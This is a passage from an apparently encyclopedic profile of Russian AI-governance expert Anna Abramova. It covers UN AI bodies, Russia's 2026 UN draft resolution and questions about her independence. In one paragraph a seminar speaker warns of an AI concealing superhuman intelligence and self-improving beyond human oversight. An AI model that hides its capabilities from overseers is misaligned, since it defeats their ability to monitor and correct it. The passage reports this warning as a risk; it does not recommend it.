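On 19 December 2024, Abramova presented the report's main recommendations in Vienna at an event of UNCITRAL, the UN commission that drafts model laws for international trade. She spoke about AI's impact on the global trading system, including the opportunities for global regulation of AI and data, according to the MGIMO AI Centre's *Ms Abramova presented the recommendations of the report* (2024). UNCITRAL was a fitting audience because the Advisory Body had named it as a suitable agency to start work on the global data framework, though the Centre's summary doesn't specifically mention that proposal.

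On 1 July 2025, she spoke in Moscow to the AI section of a council on the digital economy attached to the Federation Council, the upper house of Russia's parliament. Members of the house, federal officials and large IT companies attended. According to the MGIMO AI Centre's *Anna Abramova Addresses the Federation Council on Global AI Governance*, she presented the report's key provisions and emphasised the central role of UN bodies in developing coordinated rules. The meeting also discussed technical standards and citizens' digital rights. Her audience included people who could put the report's ideas into national law, although the notice records no decision to do so.

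### Did her prediction come true?

The international part of her prediction came true quickly, as the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 included commitments to a scientific panel and a global dialogue. Arevik Martirosyan, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, writes that the Compact largely reproduced the Advisory Body's provisions on new AI institutions. She suggests that starting with experts may have been a way to advance the main recommendations before governments could argue over them.

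However, leaders adopted the Compact only three days after the final report appeared, so negotiators must have settled most of the text beforehand. They could have taken the ideas from the Advisory Body's earlier work or from elsewhere. Natorski cites a 2023 review that found 47 proposals for international AI institutions, and scholars had already suggested an AI version of the UN's climate panel. Abramova was right about where the ideas were going, but some were already headed there, and the Advisory Body was not their only source.

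On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly passed resolution 79/325, which provided for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with civilian AI. The Scientific Panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, which is close to what the Advisory Body had proposed. Its annual reports are to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so the panel can warn governments about a danger but not tell them which law to pass.

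The UN launched the Global Dialogue at an informal meeting in New York in September 2025. In *The UN's AI warnings grow louder*, Chow (2025) found it unclear whether such meetings would affect AI development, since UN advice does not bind Silicon Valley companies, but he credited the UN with offering a more inclusive path.

According to the MGIMO AI Centre's *Anna Abramova Took Part in a UN Open Meeting* (2026), the Scientific Panel was formally established on 12 February 2026 and first met on 6 March. That day, Abramova took part in an open question-and-answer meeting where organisations and experts could learn about the Panel's mandate and suggest priorities. The Centre's notice does not describe her as a member of the Panel.

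The Scientific Panel launched its preliminary report in New York on 1 July 2026, as noted in CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The report covers seven areas, including AI science, the economy, security and human rights. IISD (2026) reported that the Panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Guterres told governments, "do not wait".

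Five days later, the Global Dialogue opened its first full session in Geneva, with diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. All 193 UN member states were invited, and the Scientific Panel's findings informed the discussion, as the Advisory Body had wanted. The resolution schedules one meeting a year for 2026 and 2027, whereas the Advisory Body had asked for two a year.

The other five recommendations have made less progress, and resolution 79/325 created none of them. In September 2025, Guterres said he would soon begin consultations on a global fund. At the July 2026 launch, he was still promising to set out proposals "soon" to help countries build capacity, according to a United Nations transcript. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies covers the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, so its work partly overlaps with what was intended for the AI office. So far,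 the UN has mainly adopted the proposals that require the least of governments. The standards exchange and the data framework would be harder to agree on than meetings, because governments and companies would have to settle definitions and access to valuable data.

The national half of Abramova's prediction is much harder to test. Martirosyan describes one way it could happen, with countries keeping their own systems but referring to shared guidelines and technical standards in their laws. The record of the final report's follow-up includes no law clearly derived from it. Even if a country required risk assessments or human oversight of AI, its lawmakers could have taken the idea from UNESCO, the OECD or another government. Abramova's phrase "in one way or another" makes the prediction even harder to disprove, because almost any later AI law will share some idea with a report this broad.

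## Her views on international AI rules and Russia's position at the UN

Abramova has published little on international AI rules under her name alone. Her fullest argument is in the section she wrote with Anna Sytnik and Alexandra Ulanova for Elena Zinovieva's volume on AI and diplomacy, and most of her talks are recorded only in short notices from the MGIMO AI Centre. Russia's official position is much better documented. Her views overlap with it, but statements by the ministry that owns her university are not reliable evidence of what she thinks where her own record has gaps.

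### Data and "AI colonialism"

The author list in Zinovieva and colleagues credits Abramova, jointly with her two co-authors, only with the section on AI regulation in international politics. They must have finished it after she joined the Advisory Body, because they mention a Moscow conference from November 2023. Nobody has said who wrote which passage, so she put her name to these claims but may not have come up with them.

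Sytnik, Abramova and Ulanova write that a language model trains by predicting the next word, and does this better with more data. Rich countries and large companies hold most of the resources needed for training. A company with many users can extract more data from their activity, and the "Global North" often uses poorer countries as a source of cheap labour for labelling data. They call the resulting inequality "digital colonialism" or "AI colonialism", and add that Russia raised the same danger in 2023, in its concept for a UN convention on information security.

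Fajarnes gave a similar warning about raw data at Abramova's session in 2020. The mechanism is plausible, but the authors give no figures for it and propose no remedy, such as payment for data or shared access to computing. The Advisory Body's final report went further the following year by recommending a global fund and a data framework.

The authors also expect AI to help split the internet. After the first stage of training, developers refine a chatbot using feedback from people, and the authors argue that this stage depends on the worldview of the country or region where the developers work. They think ChatGPT and Ernie, from the Chinese company Baidu, would probably explain the US–China trade war differently, but they did not test this. If they are right, common rules will be harder to write, because governments that all want AI to be truthful may still disagree about which answers are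 true.

### New UN bodies and closed clubs

The three authors leave open whether new UN initiatives on AI are worthwhile. They report Russia's view that supranational oversight bodies for AI are unacceptable, but do not say whether they share it. They advise governments to define the powers of any new UN body on AI clearly, so that it does not repeat work under way elsewhere, for example in the UN's working group on information security. Just before this advice, they mention the Advisory Body but not that one of them was a member.

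They criticize the United States more sharply, writing that it wants to develop norms behind the scenes in closed formats such as the G7 and spread them to the rest of the world, while Russia promotes cooperation on the basis of equality. This is the most political claim published under Abramova's name, and the authors offer little evidence for it. The final report partly supports it, because the G7 members were the only countries in all seven of the initiatives it sampled. That shows a small group of rich countries is overrepresented, but it doesn't show that the United States prefers to work behind closed doors.

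Abramova's more recent work is less combative. Her 2026 article in the Russian journal *Artificial Societies* is about demand for AI in the creative industries. She treats regulation, ethics and digital infrastructure as factors that determine this demand, according to MGIMO AI Centre's *New Article by Anna Abramova on the Role of AI*. At a round table on international cooperation in St Petersburg in November 2025, she stressed education, responsible use and the training of specialists, as reported in MGIMO AI Centre's *Anna Abramova Speaks at the International Forum “IT-Dialogue 2025”* (2025).

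In June 2025 she spoke at a seminar of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation whose founders include Alibaba and Tencent. MGIMO AI Centre's *Anna Abramova Participates in Discussion on Global AI Safety and Governance* (2025) records that she outlined her centre's view of possible approaches to global regulation, but the Centre did not publish that view.

### War and manipulation, but not loss of control

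The section in Zinovieva's volume names two main threats to international security: military uses of AI, and the manipulation of public opinion with generated text, images and video. It does not discuss AI systems that escape human control, or any global catastrophe. It ends by noting the world's extreme concern about the speed of AI development and the need for regulation as soon as possible, but does not describe what could happen without regulation. The Centre's summaries of Abramova's article and talks do not mention loss of control either.

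The section doesn't show that Abramova dismisses the risk. It is short and dates from 2023, and the Advisory Body heard fears of human extinction while she was a member.

In December 2025, Abramova's university, MGIMO, held a seminar on AI and international security with the PIR Center, a Russian think tank. Yulia Tseshkovskaya, who sits on the think tank's advisory board, warned there that an AI system might conceal that it had surpassed human intelligence and then improve itself faster than people could follow. By the time anyone noticed, she said, it might be too late to intervene (PIR Center, 2025). Abramova has made no comparable statement.

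### Common measures and model rules

Abramova has pursued common standards mostly through technical groups. The largest project was at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), where she joined an expert group on "AI readiness". MGIMO AI Centre's *Anna Abramova joined the ITU international expert group on AI readiness assessment* describes the aim as a framework that countries and organisations can use to judge how ready they are for AI and where they need to improve. In July 2025 she attended a workshop in Geneva as part of the group's work, along with specialists from Saudi and Chinese state bodies. Her talk there, "Assessing AI Readiness in the International Economy: Challenges for Global Trade", combined her two main subjects (MGIMO AI Centre, 2025).

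The ITU published the resulting report, *AI Ready*, in January 2026. It draws on 88 specialists from 38 countries, according to MGIMO AI Centre's *Anna Abramova Contributed to the Preparation of an International Telecommunication Union (ITU) Report* (2026). The Centre lists Abramova as a co-author and credits her with contributions on digital skills, innovation, regulation, standards and international coordination. Those are a lot of topics for one of so many contributors, and the Centre does not identify any text as hers. The ITU sees the report, which is not itself a standard, as a foundation for later standards and for tools countries can use to assess themselves.

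The project resembles her AI ethics index, since both require countries to accept a common measure. But readiness is easier to agree on than ethics. A government with skilled staff and fast networks can be fully ready to adopt AI and still use it to treat people unfairly.

Her second group, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), deals with AI in public-private partnerships, the contracts under which companies finance, build or run public infrastructure. In November 2025, UNECE published an introductory policy brief, the first in a series; later briefs are to cover project planning, financial modelling, public consultation and procurement. Abramova contributed to it, and the MGIMO AI Centre (2025) called her the group's co-chair. Thirteen days later she spoke on a UNECE panel in Geneva, and the MGIMO AI Centre (2025) called her a member, so her exact rank is uncertain.

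The subject is narrow, but it could matter more than another set of principles. If a government writes a non-binding recommendation on data confidentiality into a construction contract, a court can enforce it. There is no sign so far that any government has used the UNECE brief this way.

The third group, an expert council that Abramova joined in 2025, is the closest to legislation. It advises the Interparliamentary Assembly of the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a grouping of former Soviet republics, and a related communications body. The council helps to prepare model laws, templates that national parliaments can adopt, change or ignore. The MGIMO AI Centre (2025) reported that in March 2025 the council approved proposals for the 2026–2028 programme of model laws and discussed a draft "On Artificial Intelligence Technologies". The experts wanted clear definitions first, since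 later rules would depend on them. The Centre does not say that Abramova drafted any of it, and there is no record of an adopted text.

### Russian officials and the UN in 2020

The Russian government favored the UN before any of these projects began. At the December 2020 conference, where Abramova moderated the session on international approaches, Natalia Babekina of Russia's digital ministry called for coordinated action under the UN. She suggested developing AI standards at the ITU, with governments, academics and professional associations taking part. MGIMO University's summary of her speech also mentions the ITU's early work on "AI readiness indices", the subject of a report Abramova later co-wrote.

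Sofia Zakharova, from the presidential administration, said Russia was ready to help develop international arrangements. Ilya Timokhov of the foreign ministry thought internet platforms should avoid showing content that national law forbids. He wanted states to make sure that algorithms respected both human rights obligations, including freedom of speech, and national laws against terrorism and extremism. He did not explain what should happen when those obligations and laws conflict.

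Like Russian participants in the session, Irakli Khodeli of UNESCO supported global rules. He argued that universal standards needed an effective regulatory instrument at the global level. The summary does not give Abramova's own opinion, and her moderating the session does not mean she agreed with its speakers.

### Sovereignty, BRICS and the "global majority"

Russian officials have since put more emphasis on sovereignty and on partners outside the West. In December 2025, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said that BRICS, the group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, "clearly advocates for the UN's coordinating role". He wanted the work to follow national legislation and the UN Charter, respect state sovereignty and help close the digital divide. In TASS's *BRICS countries actively working to harmonize their approaches to AI*, he also admitted that BRICS had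 not yet developed common standards.

Two days later, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told a conference that Russia was working closely on AI regulation with partners from the "global majority", a Russian term for countries outside the West. In the same address, reported in TASS's *Russia cooperates with countries of global majority on AI regulation* (2025), he presented the new UN Convention against Cybercrime as a Russian initiative. In February 2026, he told the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, that Russia wanted "similar agreements" on AI, according to TASS's *Russia interested to reach agreements in AI sphere with partners*.

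The cybercrime convention is a treaty, so Lavrov seems to want something firmer than soft law. This is compatible with Russia's rejection of supranational oversight, because states choose whether to join a treaty and can write one without creating an authority above themselves. Such a treaty would still leave open who checks whether governments keep their promises, a problem the Advisory Body identified.

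### Two votes at the UN in 2026

In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Russia therefore either voted in favour or did not vote. The US delegate called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026).

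The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists a Russian, Neznamov, but not Abramova. He is the Sberbank manager who chairs the AI Ethics Code's commission. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of him. Its delegate objected to his links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, and saw a potential conflict of interest.

In November 2026, Russia proposed its own resolution. It was meant to review the first year of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in talks between governments, and to confirm member states' support for both. It affirmed the UN's central coordinating role and called for technology transfer, stronger "digital sovereignty" and a smaller digital divide, according to RAPSI (2026), a Russian legal news agency. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Kommersant (2026) reported that the text left out military uses of AI and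 included a clause on protecting human rights throughout an AI system's life.

The General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. Russian outlets reported 42 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47, but it gives the same figure for a separate vote on trade, so the 47 may be a mistake. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

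Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy representative at the UN, said some states had opposed giving priority to developing countries, as well as wording in the draft that expressed concern about a few companies and states controlling the technology. He said Western governments were using tricks to delay important decisions. Vesti (2026), a Russian state news outlet, also reported his view that the draft's supporters wanted a digital future without "diktat" from certain countries and corporations.

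Chumakov's explanation fits the United States better than the other opponents. The United States had objected to the Panel itself in February. The European Union, Canada, Australia, Norway and Switzerland had welcomed the Panel, yet they opposed Russia's draft nine months later. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence another UN digital process before the substantive talks had begun. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly about procedure.

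Chumakov acknowledged complaints about parallel negotiations and selective quotation from the Global Dialogue's summary, and said Russia had removed the most problematic passages. Some governments he might have expected to win over also had doubts. Mexico voted in favour but asked countries to respect the existing mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue. Concern for developing countries was a reason for support, but it also led Zambia to abstain, because there was no secure funding for poorer countries to take part in the next Dialogue.

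### Where Abramova and the government agree

Abramova and the Russian government agree most clearly on the central role of the UN, which the MGIMO AI Centre says she stressed in her Federation Council talk. The section in Zinovieva's volume also expresses the government's concern about a few rich countries controlling data and technology. But many governments and UN officials hold both views, so this agreement is weak evidence that she follows instructions.

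Abramova and her co-authors reported Russia's position on supranational oversight without stating their own. There is no record of her calling for an AI treaty like the one Lavrov wants or commenting on Russia's November draft. Her AI ethics index leaves room for national priorities. But she has also drawn on OECD principles and worked with the OECD's experts, even though the section in Zinovieva's volume lists the OECD among the places where the United States advances its own initiatives. In practice, she has been more willing to use Western-led work than the official language about the "global majority" would suggest.

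Her public record contains no open disagreement with the government. The final report does not show disagreement either, since members did not have to endorse every point. The lack of open disagreement is only weak evidence that she fully agrees, because most of the record comes from her own centre, which has little reason to publicise a dispute with its ministry.

### Can an expert at a ministry's university be independent?

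The doubt about Abramova's independence is reasonable. The foreign ministry that negotiates for Russia at the UN also owns her university, and she has served in Russian delegations. Members of the Advisory Body served in a personal capacity, but her centre blurred this when it invited federal officials, companies and academics to discuss the interim report in February 2024. One of the two sessions was about what new international institutions could mean for the Russian AI market, which is a national question. MGIMO AI Centre's *Discussion on the Interim report "Governing AI for Humanity"* (2024) introduces her as "a Russian representative" on the body. This may just be careless wording, but it suggests that her colleagues did not see the personal capacity as very important.

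The UN also has good reasons to include people like her. Rules meant to cover Russia will work better if someone involved knows its companies, laws and officials. An expert with access to the government can also report the results back to it, as Abramova did at the Federation Council. A rule against state ties would exclude many others. The Scientific Panel's Japanese member, Yutaka Matsuo, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Company ties are just as common, and the Panel has members from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce.

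Some of these ties are more constraining than others. A professor who advises a government can usually criticise it and keep the job, but Russian academics who contradict their government on foreign policy face much greater risks. The concern is therefore strongest on subjects where Russia has a position to defend, such as oversight bodies or weapons, and where an expert might stay silent. It is weaker for work such as the ITU's readiness report, because dozens of co-authors from other countries could see and challenge her contributions.

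Greater openness would help more than excluding such experts. When the General Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel, the United Kingdom urged the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. The Advisory Body did not publish who had disagreed with what. If it had, readers could compare Abramova's positions with Russia's directly.
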